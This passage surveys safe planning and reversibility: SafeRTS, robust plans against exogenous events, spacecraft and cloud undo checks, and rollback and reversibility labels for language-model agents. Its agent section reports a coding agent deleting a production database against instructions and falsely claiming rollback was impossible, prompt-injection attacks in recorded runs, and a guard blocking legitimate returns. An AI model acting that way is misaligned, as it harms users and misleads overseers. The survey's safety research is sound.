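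- In the traffic domain, the agent crosses a grid of 50 by 50 cells full of moving obstacles. It knows how they move. About a tenth of the cells are bunkers, which obstacles can't enter.
- In the racetrack domain, a car steers around fixed obstacles and can change its speed in each direction by at most one per step.

LSS-LRTA\* failed in a significant share of the runs in both domains, even when it had time to examine 1,000 states per action.

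### Keeping a safe state within reach

The remedy requires the user to supply a test that recognizes some states from which the goal is probably still reachable. Cserna and colleagues call these states safe. (In the work on faults in learned policies, "safe" meant avoiding listed failures, whatever the goal.) On the racetrack, the test accepts any state in which the car is standing still, and in traffic, any state in which the agent is in a bunker.

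Their algorithm, SafeRTS, divides its time between looking for the goal and looking for ways to reach a safe state:

1. It explores 10 states in the same way as LSS-LRTA\*.
2. It takes the most promising state at the edge of the explored area and examines up to 10 more states to find a path from there to a safe state. A second heuristic estimates how many steps this will take. For a car, that is the number of steps it needs to brake.
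3. If it finds a path, it records that a safe state is within reach from every state on the path and every explored state that leads to it. If it finds none, it doubles the limit of 10 for the next round. A success resets the limit.
4. When time runs out, it looks for the most promising edge state whose path from the agent passes through a recorded state, and moves the agent to the last recorded state on that path.

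The agent therefore stops only where it already knows a path to a safe state, and it can follow that path if the next search finds nothing better. If a search finds no recorded state, the agent stays where it is and keeps searching, provided that the domain has an action that changes nothing. In the example with the wall, SafeRTS would find a path to a standstill if the car kept its speed, but none if it accelerated.

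Two simpler methods did worse. One only checked whether any of the states that LSS-LRTA\* explored anyway were safe, which reduced failures but still left many. The other searched in all directions for a safe state up to ten steps away before it pursued the goal. It kept the agent much safer than LSS-LRTA\*, but the car could never go too fast to stop within ten steps.

SafeRTS never failed in the reported experiments, and it reached the goal sooner than the other real-time methods. In traffic, it took only slightly longer than A\*, which plans the whole route before moving. A\* would not have worked there in practice, because the obstacles would have moved by the time its plan was ready.

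Cserna and colleagues also prove that SafeRTS always reaches the goal under certain conditions, including that the agent starts in a safe state, that the goal is reachable from every safe state, and that the agent can wait in any safe state without anything changing. The traffic domain doesn't meet these conditions, because the agent may start outside a bunker and the obstacles might keep it from ever reaching the goal. The proof also assumes a slightly different rule for choosing where to move from the one in step 4, which the experiments used because it performed slightly better. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the perfect record seen in the experiments.

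No algorithm can guarantee that an agent acting in real time will avoid dead ends in every domain. Suppose the agent must choose between two branches, one of which leads to a dead end, and can examine only *k* states first. If the branches look the same for more than *k* states, the agent can only guess, and it may choose the one that leads to the dead end.

The method also depends on the user's test for safe states. A test that counts every stop as safe is correct on an empty racetrack, but it would make SafeRTS treat a stop on a railway crossing as safe too. If the test recognizes very few safe states, the agent can hardly move. In both simulations, the planner's model matched the simulated world exactly, so the effect of a wrong model, such as one that overestimates a car's brakes, was not tested.

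The algorithm could use a different test to protect something other than the goal. Cserna and colleagues give the example of hosting a party while always being able to restore the house by dawn. At every step, the algorithm would make sure it still had a way to undo the damage. They expect this adaptation to be easy but did not try it.

### Proving safety and proving dead ends

Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, argue that proving which states are safe is a more practical way to avoid dead ends than proving which states are dead ends. A state is safe if at least one of its successors is safe, but it is a dead end only if all its successors are dead ends.

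Suppose the agent has three choices in each step and the nearest safe state is ten steps away. A proof of safety needs only one ten-step path. To show that no path to a safe state exists, a program may have to rule out all 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of ten actions, and then all the longer ones, although many sequences may lead to the same states, which reduces the work. A proof of safety also shows that every state that can reach the path is safe, whereas finding a dead end doesn't settle whether the state before it is safe if that state has another possible way out. In the worst case, neither kind of proof is easier. If the only safe states are goal states, proving safety means solving the original planning problem.

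The 2019 paper improves SafeRTS in two ways. First, the program stores the dead ends it finds through failed proofs, so that it doesn't explore them again. This saved only 0.5 to 2.5 percent of the work and had no statistically significant effect on performance.

The second improvement is to finish exploring before trying to prove any state safe. Suppose the way from state *x* to safety leads through state *y*, at the edge of the explored area. Proving that *y* is safe takes fewer steps than proving it for *x* directly, and it also shows that *x* is safe. SafeRTS alternates between exploring and proving, so it often spends time on proofs for states that are no longer at the edge when it has to choose a move. The new framework, RTFS, sets aside a fixed share of the time for each task and does the proofs last.

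The old domains were poor tests of such improvements. On the racetrack, one early decision can determine most of the travel time. Even a version of LSS-LRTA\* with a perfect dead-end detector became 50 times slower when it had more time to plan, probably because the car kept returning to the same places. SafeRTS also beat RTFS on the racetrack with short and medium planning times, and the results in traffic were inconclusive.

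Cserna and colleagues therefore designed Airspace, in which an aircraft must fly 100,000 cells. Its speed equals its altitude, which it can change by one in each step. Obstacles block 5 percent of the cells above altitude 1, while altitudes 0 and 1 have no obstacles and count as safe. The table shows averages for four altitudes.

| Altitude | Share of states that are safe | Steps to a safe state | States examined in a successful proof | States examined in a failed proof |
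|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 70% | 14 | 18 | 3 |
| 15 | 35% | 25 | 45 | 13 |
| 19 | 6% | 32 | 68 | 7 |

Contrary to what the asymmetry suggests, failed proofs took less work than successful ones here, probably because an aircraft in a dead end has an obstacle close ahead and few moves left to examine. How much harder it is to prove a dead end therefore depends on the domain.

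RTFS flew faster on average than SafeRTS in Airspace. In an easier version with fewer obstacles, adjusting how it explored and reserving 90 percent of the time for proofs doubled its performance. All the planners in the 2019 experiments avoided every dead end, so these improvements were only in speed.

### Events the agent doesn't control

The obstacles in the traffic domain move predictably, but *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) studies agents whose surroundings change unpredictably. Like an action, an event has preconditions and effects, but it may not occur even when its preconditions hold. In one of the paper's domains, an underwater vehicle collects samples in an area that ships pass through, and a ship that enters the vehicle's cell destroys it. In the other, called Perestroika, an agent crosses a field of platforms, some of which shrink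 and disappear, killing the agent if it is still on one.

After each action, any set of events that don't interfere with one another can occur. With 20 such events, one action can have 2^20 = 1,048,576 outcomes. Because of this, the FOND planner PRP solved only one of the 12 test tasks within half an hour.

Chrpa and colleagues call a state safe if no sequence of events can turn it into a dead end, so the agent could wait there indefinitely. For example, the agent may be in a cell that no ship can enter or on a platform that never shrinks. To move between safe states, the agent uses a robust plan, a fixed sequence of actions that works whatever events occur. The program tracks every fact that events might have changed by each step and allows an action only if its preconditions are certain to hold. If a ship needs eight steps to reach the vehicle's path and the vehicle will have crossed after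 five, the crossing is robust.

The agent starts with an ordinary plan that limits the number of unsafe steps in a row. It carries out the longest part that is certain to succeed and end in a safe state. If no part qualifies, it looks for a robust detour to the next safe state, and if there is none, it waits and tries again. The table shows how many of 100 runs succeeded with each method, as a range over the six tasks in each domain.

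| Method | Underwater vehicle | Perestroika |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is impossible | 49–98 | 1–24 |
| Replan after every event | 47–93 | 0–15 |
| Retreat to a safe state when danger is close | 80–100 | 83–100 |
| Move between safe states by robust plans | 100 | 100 |

In 10 of the 12 tasks, the agent that replanned after every event succeeded less often than the one that replanned only when its plan failed.

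An agent using the safest method may get stuck. For example, no robust plan can get it across three shrinking platforms in a row, because the last one may disappear while the agent is on it. A policy that reacts to events could get the agent across by having it wait on the first platform until the other two are large enough, and step back if the first becomes too small.

### What reversibility contributes

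In the 2020 method, experts have to specify the safe states. Chrpa, Pilát and Med (2021), in *On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena*, derive them from the reversibility of events. A ship that moves away can come back, and a platform that disappears can reappear, but nothing reverses a collision. A state is safe if the goal is reachable from it and further events can reverse every event that may occur while the agent waits. The goal then stays reachable because, as with reversible actions, there is a way back to the earlier state.

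Their planner also avoids crossings that will never become safe. Suppose a ship moves up and down a column of three cells. If the vehicle crosses in the middle row, the ship is never more than one cell away. In the bottom row, the vehicle can wait until the ship is at the top. This assumes fairness, meaning the ship eventually gets there.

All 16 test tasks had a solution of this kind, and the new method solved all of them. The 2020 method solved only five, because its agent got stuck in eight tasks and its planner found no plan within ten minutes in the other three. But waiting for the right moment can take a long time. In one task with three ships, a 29-action plan took an average of 136 steps.

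Reversible actions can also reduce the need for a list of safe states, as Chrpa and colleagues point out in their work on universal and uniform reversibility. As long as the goal is reachable, an agent has to search for a safety proof only when it doesn't already know a reverse plan for its next action. But events can interfere with a reverse plan. For example, an agent can reverse a step onto a shrinking platform by stepping back, unless the platform disappears first.

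### Plans that withstand any sequence of events

The 2020 and 2021 methods assume that only one set of events occurs after each action, so a ship moves at most one cell while the vehicle moves one. If real ships are faster, a crossing that the program classifies as robust may end in a collision. Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, drop this assumption and allow any finite sequence of events between two actions. A ship may then travel the length of its route in that time, so the vehicle can't safely cross the route on the surface and has to dive or stay on its own side.

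To check a plan under this stricter definition, the program sets up a planning task whose solutions are sequences of events that would make the plan fail. The plan is robust exactly when this task has no solution, and deciding whether a plan is robust is PSPACE-complete. Of 18 plans from a planner that ignored events, only eight were robust. A faster check based on the delete relaxation gave the same results on these plans. It never accepts a plan that could fail, but it may reject a robust one.

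Suppose a ship has three units of fuel and needs four to reach the row where the vehicle is to cross. The crossing is safe, but the relaxation ignores fuel consumption and treats the ship's whole route as dangerous. *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2026) removes this weakness by determining exactly which variables could have been changed by events at each step. Its methods find a robust plan whenever one exists, and an optimal one if the heuristic is admissible. The agent can carry out such a plan without observing its surroundings, which is useful under water. But the plan is only as reliable as the model's list of events and initial state. If the ship actually has four units of fuel, the exact method approves a crossing that can destroy the vehicle, while the relaxation would have rejected it.

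## Reversibility checks in spacecraft, cloud management and language-model agents

The ships and vehicles in these experiments were simulated, but engineers have also built reversibility checks for real equipment. An early one was part of a spacecraft controller. *A Reactive Planner for a Model-Based Executive* (Williams and Nayak, 1997) describes the controller's planner, Burton, which takes irreversible actions only to repair failures.

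### The spacecraft rule

One example is the main engine of the Cassini spacecraft, which receives propellant through a network of valves. Some are pyro valves, which can open or close only once, so firing one can permanently cut off part of the propulsion system.

Williams and Nayak keep irreversible actions away from Burton because it acts on the most likely state of the spacecraft, which may not be the true one, and has to react too quickly to examine long-term consequences. Decisions about pyro valves therefore belong to a slower planner or to human operators.

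Burton doesn't search for a way back during the flight. A program labels the possible values of each component in advance, starting with components that don't depend on any others:

1. A step is allowed if all the component values it requires are labeled reversible.
2. A value is labeled reversible if allowed steps lead from the component's present value to it and back again.

The control unit that sends commands to the valves can be switched on and off, so both of its values are reversible. The valve driver can be switched only while the control unit is on. Since "on" is a reversible value of the control unit, both of the driver's values are reversible too. A pyro valve cannot return to "unfired" once it has fired, so "fired" is not labeled reversible.

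This works because the dependencies between components contain no loops. Williams and Nayak prove that if Burton can reach each of several goals separately by reversible steps, it can also reach them together. During the flight, Burton needs only one table lookup per goal to check whether the goals are achievable, and it chooses the next command in constant time on average. The spacecraft model has more than 80 variables and so more than 2^80 states, but the tables grow only in proportion to the number of variables.

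The exception for repairs is necessary because no command makes a working component fail, so resetting a failed driver is irreversible. Like making a first backup, this is harmless, but a strict rule would forbid the reset.

### An undo command for cloud servers

Cloud services are harder to analyze, because one setting can change many resources at once. Administrators who rent servers from Amazon Web Services manage them through a fixed set of commands. A few wrong ones can delete a disk volume that a business depends on, as Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, point out. They built a tool that works as follows:

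1. Before making changes, the administrator sets a checkpoint, and the tool records the state of the machines, disks and network addresses.
2. If something goes wrong, the administrator asks for a rollback, and the tool records the current state.
3. The tool translates both states into PDDL, with the current state as the initial state and the checkpoint as the goal.
4. A version of the planner FF finds a sequence of commands that leads back, and the tool carries it out.

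If the administrator terminates a machine that had a fixed network address, the rollback plan undeletes the machine, starts it and gives it the address again.

Weber and colleagues explain that a tool can't reliably undo changes on Amazon's service by running the opposite of each command in reverse order. An auto-scaling rule, for example, keeps a certain number of machines running. If a new rule has started extra machines and a tool terminates them while the rule is still in force, the rule will replace them. A planner can find an order of commands that works.

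Amazon has no "undelete" command. The tool makes one possible by replacing every deletion with a pseudo-deletion, which only marks the resource as deleted. The real deletion happens when the administrator confirms the changes with a "commit" command. Data61 (2014), the research organization that released the tool, warns that Amazon keeps charging for the resource until then. The tool gives administrators time to notice a mistake, but they can't recover the resource after the commit.

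### Checking 35 operations in advance

The rollback tool searches for a way back only after the change. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) added a check that can warn the administrator beforehand. They described 35 Amazon operations in PDDL, including launching and stopping machines, attaching disks and changing scaling groups. For each operation, the checker considers the possible states before it and the possible outcomes, then uses the planner to search for a way back from each outcome.

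Very few actions would count as reversible if undoing them had to restore every property exactly. Stopping a machine and starting it again can change its dynamic network address, and a replacement for a deleted resource gets a new identifier and creation time. Weber and colleagues therefore let users list the properties they need to be able to restore, and the checker removes the others from the model. It also removes unrecoverable failures, such as a machine that stays in the "initializing" state forever and ignores all commands. With these simplifications and the pseudo-deletions, the checker solved 1,330 planning problems in 11 seconds.

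The planner also prepares for commands that fail. In the method's patent, *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*, Wada and Weber (2016) assume that a command that has failed once would fail again, so a plan can't rely on repeating it. This is the opposite of the fairness assumption in FOND planning. It is safer when a disk is full, but it rejects plans that would succeed by retrying over an unreliable connection. The patent also describes a mode that blocks irreversible commands or replaces them with reversible ones.

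Daum and colleagues found that the check was unsound. To limit the number of states, the checker selected the operations that directly reverse the effects of the operation being tested. It varied only the facts that these operations mention and set all the others to false.

This can go wrong if the reversing operation requires a stopped machine and stopping a machine permanently releases its address. Because the reversing operation doesn't mention addresses, the checker assumes that the machine has none. It finds a plan that stops the machine and concludes that the original operation can be undone. If the machine does have an address, that plan loses it.

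The checker could also make the opposite mistake, because its model allowed states that can't occur. On Amazon's service, a stopped machine never has an associated address. The original PDDL model didn't rule out this combination, so the checker reported that starting a machine can't be undone. Weber and colleagues proposed that Amazon or the administrator add such implicit preconditions by hand, and wrote a second version of the model that includes them.

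Daum and colleagues repeated the test on both versions with their contingent-planning method, which derives facts about reachable states automatically.

| | Weber and colleagues' checker | Contingent planning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Wrongly rejects operations with missing preconditions | All operations correct |
| Model with added preconditions | All operations correct | All operations correct |
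| Planning time per model | 3 seconds | 15.3 and 15.7 seconds |

The unsound shortcut therefore caused no errors on these 35 operations, but only the sound test could establish that. Both methods found that one operation, create-autoscaling-group, can't be undone. A further test by Daum and colleagues showed that it is rectifiable, so nothing is permanently lost. An administrator told only that it can't be undone might avoid a harmless operation.

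Getting a sound result took only twelve extra seconds, but this model was also an easy case. At most 22 facts were relevant to any one test, which allows about 4.2 million combinations, so even checking every combination would have been feasible, unlike in many of the competition domains.

Weber and colleagues describe a positive result from their checker as a formal guarantee that any sequence of the approved operations can be undone. Even with a sound checker, the guarantee covers only the properties in the model. They found that everyday tasks, such as upgrading an application or adding a slave to a database server, can be undone once the model leaves out the properties that don't matter. The checkpoints also didn't record the contents of machines or disks. If a program deletes rows from a database, the tool can restore the server and its connections, but it has no record of the rows.

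The planner was fast enough for practical use. The longest rollback plan that Weber and colleagues needed in practice had 20 steps. Carrying out a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds, far longer than finding it. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* (2020) later divided the planning into parts that run in parallel, to avoid exponential growth in planning time. In their 2026 paper on lifted planning, Morak and colleagues still cited cloud management as the area where researchers had demonstrated the practical use of reversibility.

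### Rollback for language-model agents

Language-model agents now do much of the same work as those administrators, often with access to the data as well as the servers. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his production database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost.

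Recent systems give agents better ways to go back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. A program can always restore the agent's earlier context by deleting the newer text, but it can restore the world only if the actions have inverses. Most of the new systems work mainly on things that the program running the agent controls:

- *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a complete snapshot of an agent's long-term memory whenever the memory changes. A user can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier version. Effects on outside services remain.
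- *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its working environment together, but keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can use it.
- *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a rollback tool. The instructions tell it to use the tool when it is making no progress or has relied on a wrong assumption, and the agent has to give a reason.

When a language-model agent decides for itself when to return to an earlier state, it must first notice that something is wrong. A snapshot also helps only if it includes whatever the agent changed, so restoring a sandbox doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent.

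*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory and state, found that only 27 (about 6 percent) offer any kind of rollback, including correcting a stored memory or compensating for a half-finished task. Even fewer offer a way to undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion.

For such effects, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes returning to a checkpoint and then running a compensating action for each one. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing systems that do something similar. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it sets up a task, and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS, which repairs cloud systems, keeps a stack of executed actions that a separate undo agent can revert.

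Reversing an agent's steps one by one runs into the problem that led Weber and colleagues to use a planner. It fails if an auto-scaling rule replaces every machine that the undo agent terminates. A planner could look for a different order, but it would need a model of what each command does. These two systems instead rely on recorded steps and generated compensations.

### Looking for an inverse before each call

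Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, comes closer to a reversibility check in the planning sense. It examines each tool call that would change something and blocks the call if it can't find an acceptable way to undo it. The knowledge comes from rules that a person writes for each domain. A rule can state that

- another tool reverses the call exactly
- the call can be reversed as long as some condition holds
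- another tool compensates for the call at a certain loss, such as a cancellation fee
- the call uses something up irreversibly
- the call has an effect outside the system.

POLAR gives each possible undo step a score between 0 and 1. For an exact inverse, the score is the rule author's confidence *w* in the rule. For a compensating action, it is *w* · (1 − loss). The last two kinds of rule give a score of 0. If the agent proposes several calls at once, POLAR uses the lowest score. It blocks anything below 0.80.

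For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.81, so the call goes ahead. The formula doesn't distinguish between a guaranteed 20 percent loss and a 20 percent doubt about whether the call can be reversed.

POLAR looks up an inverse and checks its conditions against the current data, without using a planner or simulating the state after the call. It can therefore miss a way back that takes several steps nobody has listed. Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequence it finds as a hypothesis, not a proof that recovery will work.

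The tests of POLAR used six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved from 0.351 to 0.462, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.660 to 0.541. Scores fell most on the shop tasks, where POLAR blocked returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, although customers often had good reason to ask for them. GPT-OSS-120B's score on these tasks dropped from 0.455 to 0.213.

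Even the gains on the airline tasks may have little to do with reversibility. One variant of POLAR accepted only exact inverses. The airline rules contain none, so it blocked almost every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same series of tests. Blocking nearly everything worked as well as searching for ways to undo changes, presumably because a weak model makes many changes that it shouldn't. The scores also measure completed tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

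### Labels and rules for asking permission

One can also label each tool instead of running a search. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) labeled 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. For each label, they suggest a rule for when the agent may act.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
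| R0 | Changes nothing | Act freely | 333 |
| R1 | The earlier state can be restored | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A known action compensates at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without authorization | 115 |

The conditions for R1 are stricter than in planning. A record of the complete earlier state must exist, the agent must have permission to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Additional rules can change the class depending on a call's arguments. A tool without a label usually counts as R4. A deployment can also move an action to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but the original class applies if the backup fails.

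Waghmare and Sufi applied the labels to 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their software would have asked for permission. Some runs contained attacks that used instructions hidden in the data to try to take over the agent. Waghmare and Sufi could link each of 29 successful attacks to a particular call.

| Rule | Attacks stopped for approval, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
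| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every action that writes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, tracking what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

All 11 additional attacks involved retrieving web pages. Most rules treat this as harmless reading, but the software treated it as a way for private data to leave the system, which nobody can undo. The labels therefore made the checks more thorough on these runs but didn't reduce the number of requests to users, which stayed at about 1.6 per harmless run. The agents were not run again with the checks in place, so nobody knows how users would have answered or what the agents would have done next.

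### Testing whether undo commands work

Waghmare and Sufi ran commands and their supposed reversals on real software to look for side effects that a description leaves out. They tested six tools that work with the version-control system Git or the database SQLite.

Most of the ordinary cases worked. After a normal Git commit, the documented undo command restored the files, the staged changes and the position of the branch. But if the user was in the middle of merging two branches, the same command lost the record of the unfinished merge. The commit tool's R1 label therefore overstated its reversibility in this situation. In planning terms, the action is reversible only under a condition φ that nobody had written down.

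SQLite produced a similarly unexpected result. Creating a table and then deleting it normally restores the database, but if the table numbers its rows automatically, an empty internal table remains. The leftover table is harmless, and the tool's label, R2, already allowed for it.

The most serious problems arose when somebody else made changes before the undo. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. If a colleague had added a row to the new table, deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then matched its original state, so a test that only compared the two states would have passed.

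With text files, too, restoring a saved copy erased all later work, while merging the texts removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, as long as they had changed different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Whether an action could be undone sometimes depended on the software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from a more elaborate editor. Labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible would therefore be wrong in some cases.

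These tests covered a few chosen situations with small artificial files, so they don't measure how often undo commands fail. But they show that running a command can reveal errors in its description.

### Who writes the descriptions

Amazon's 35 operations were few enough for researchers to describe by hand. For hundreds of tools that keep changing, a language model could write the descriptions instead. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed 150 tools. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a more cautious class.

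Many disagreements came from unclear definitions, such as whether notifying an outsider makes an action irreversible, so half the labels weren't necessarily wrong. Sufi also took most of his ratings from an AI's suggestions, which he approved in batches. At least one suggestion wrongly classified a search tool as changing nothing, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. An agent relying on that label could overwrite a file without asking.

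Tool makers' descriptions don't establish whether an action is reversible either. The Model Context Protocol lets makers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their own label for 118 of them.

A PDDL model requires more detail than a label because it must list every relevant precondition and effect. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, wrong task descriptions were one of the main reasons programs written by a language model failed.

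POLAR ignores rules drafted by a language model until a person has approved them. That removes some errors, but POLAR can still approve a call to a tool if the author of the rules lists a valid inverse for it and overlooks an irreversible side effect.

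## Which harmful irreversible actions the planning definitions catch

Suppose an office agent has to send a client a presentation that it can't recreate if the file is lost. The planning model records files, backups, sent messages, access settings and whether the company's web shop is running, but not who has read what. The table shows which of six actions the planning definitions would flag.

| Action | Irreversible | Not rectifiable | Leads to a dead end | Lasting harm |
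|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copy of the presentation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Delete the only copy of a colleague's contract | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Put the customer list online | no | no | no | yes |
| Shut down the web shop | no | no | no | yes, in lost sales |
| Send the client the finished presentation | yes | no | no | no |
| Make the first backup of a file | yes | no | no | no |

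Exact reversibility catches both deletions but also flags two harmless actions. Rectifiability avoids those false alarms. No definition catches the publication or the shutdown.

### Effects that the model leaves out

Taking the customer list offline again restores every fact in the model, but anyone who copied the list still has it. So Waghmare and Sufi never let a saved copy lower the class of a disclosure.

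A modeler can add a fact to the model such as "outsiders have seen the list", which publishing makes true and no action deletes. Any sound test for exact reversibility will then flag the publication. But the modeler has to include such a fact in the effects of every action that might leak data. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of the successful attacks in their recorded runs to a particular call. Their software would have stopped all 29 for approval if it treated retrieving a web page as a possible leak, but only 18 if it treated this as ordinary reading. The stricter treatment added only 13 permission requests in 1,209 harmless runs.

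### Harm and costs before the undo is complete

The definitions compare only the state before the action with the state after the reverse plan, so they miss anything that happens in between. Restarting the web shop after an hour restores the model's facts, but by then some customers have bought elsewhere. One can catch such harm by listing states that must not occur even briefly, like the fail states of Jain and colleagues. The test then rejects any action that leads to such a state or can be reversed only by passing through one.

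Undoing an action can also have a high cost. According to *Revisable by Design*, an exact inverse usually has a low cost, compensation always has some cost, and an effect that nothing can compensate for is permanent. A planner that handles costs can look for the lowest-cost way to undo an action and reject the action if that cost exceeds a budget. Somebody has to choose the budget, as with the penalty *D* in probabilistic planning. *Revisable by Design* argues that the only way to lower these costs is to change the tools or the workflow, for example by adding compensating commands or postponing irreversible steps.

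Permissions are easier to include because a planning model can represent them as facts like any others. Suppose an agent removes itself from the administrators group, and only administrators can add members. A list of inverse commands would pair "remove member" with "add member", so a check based on that list would approve the removal. A planner would find that the agent can no longer apply "add member" and so cannot undo the removal without help.

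### Irreversible actions that people want

The task is to send the presentation, so an agent forbidden to take irreversible actions can't finish it. Kang and colleagues encountered this problem with POLAR, which blocks calls it can't undo. With one of the six language models, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered goods and 103 attempts to exchange them. Nobody labeled the blocked calls as harmful or legitimate, so the share of mistaken blocks is unknown.

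Rectifiability removes the false alarms for actions that only add facts, and φ-reversibility allows an action when a condition holds instead of banning it outright. If deleting a file is reversible when a backup exists, the agent can make a backup first. Daum and colleagues call such partial checks "arguably the most useful tool in practice", although their method found few of these conditions.

However, rectifiability treats every additional fact as harmless. Suppose an agent reveals a password, and the model represents this by adding the fact "outsiders know the password". All the earlier facts still hold, so the action is rectifiable. The definition can catch the disclosure only if the model also includes a fact such as "the password is secret", which the disclosure deletes. The modeler therefore has to decide in advance which additions are harmful.

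Neither definition distinguishes a payment the user wants from a mistaken one. Both payments remove money from the account, perhaps permanently, and no fact about the account tells them apart. The payment therefore needs authorization, which Waghmare and Sufi require for every irreversible action. POLAR has a mode that checks the user's recent messages for consent and asks for it if there is none, but Kang and colleagues withheld this mode's results because their records were inconsistent.

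### Damage to other people's goals

Deleting the colleague's contract doesn't lead to a dead end, because the agent can still send the presentation. One remedy is to test a set of goals 𝒢 that includes other people's. An action *a* passes in state *s* if

for every *G* in 𝒢: if there is a plan for *G* from *s*, there is also one from *a*(*s*).

If 𝒢 contains every possible set of facts, this condition is the same as rectifiability. One of the goals is then *s*, the set of all facts that were true before the action. The empty plan achieves this goal from *s*, so the condition requires a sequence of actions from *a*(*s*) to a state where all those facts hold again. Conversely, if such a sequence exists, one can carry it out and then follow any plan that worked from *s*.

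Rectifiability therefore protects everybody's goals without requiring a list of them, as long as the goals only require facts to be true. It also protects goals that nobody has, such as keeping a car's tank full forever. A shorter list of goals avoids this, but testing them separately can miss conflicts. Suppose two departments each need 40 units from a shared budget of 100, and the agent spends 50. Either department can still get its 40 units, but they can't both get them. The list must therefore also include the combined goal. (Penalties for side effects apply a related idea in reinforcement learning, by discouraging an agent from reducing the set of states it can still reach.)

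Undoing a mistake by restoring the exact earlier state can erase whatever a colleague has added since, so Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives. A planner can use these two conditions as its goal instead of the exact earlier state.

### False alarms from impossible states

A test for universal reversibility can fail because of states that never occur, which is why reversible actions in the GED domain looked irreversible. Adding invariants, statements that hold in every reachable state, removes many of these false alarms.

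But a wrong invariant can create a worse error. In the cloud model, starting a machine is reversible only because a stopped machine never has an associated address. If the provider changed that rule and nobody updated the model, the test would skip states that now occur and might classify an action that loses an address as reversible. Universal tests avoid this risk, and Daum and colleagues point out that a positive result from a universal test also remains valid when the initial state or the goal changes.

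### Exploring with a guaranteed return

All these remedies require somebody to write a more detailed model. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, have long looked for methods that need less detail. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) studies an agent that doesn't know exactly what its actions do, but has a probability for each possible model of its environment. Most exploration methods assumed that the agent could get from any state to any other, but a rover that drives into a crater may never get out.

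Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploration policy δ-safe if the agent can return home with a probability of at least δ when somebody recalls it at a random time *T*:

there is a return policy π_r such that P(the agent reaches home by following π_r from its state at time *T*) ≥ δ.

As in uniform reversibility, a single return policy has to work across the possible models, so it isn't enough for each model to have its own. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home leads up on one and left on the other. The agent doesn't know which way to go, and a wrong choice may be irreversible.

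They also show that safety is a property of whole policies rather than individual actions. For example, suppose a bridge survives each crossing with probability 0.95, and the agent must return with a probability of at least 0.8. Two round trips succeed with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, but three succeed with probability 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74, so the agent can make at most two, a limit that no fixed label for "cross the bridge" can express.

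Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that takes less computation:

1. Average the possible models, and add a penalty for moves whose outcomes are uncertain.
2. Find the policy with the best chance of returning home under this pessimistic estimate.
3. Find the exploration policy that promises to reveal the most while the estimated chance of return stays at δ or above.
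4. Take one step, update the probabilities and start again.

The method may reject safe policies, but every policy it accepts is δ-safe if the agent's initial probabilities are right. They tested it on a simulated area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. After 15,000 steps, its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, had fallen by these amounts:

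| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later presented a method that needs less computation and gives similar guarantees that the agent can return. It applies to environments where each action has only one possible outcome.

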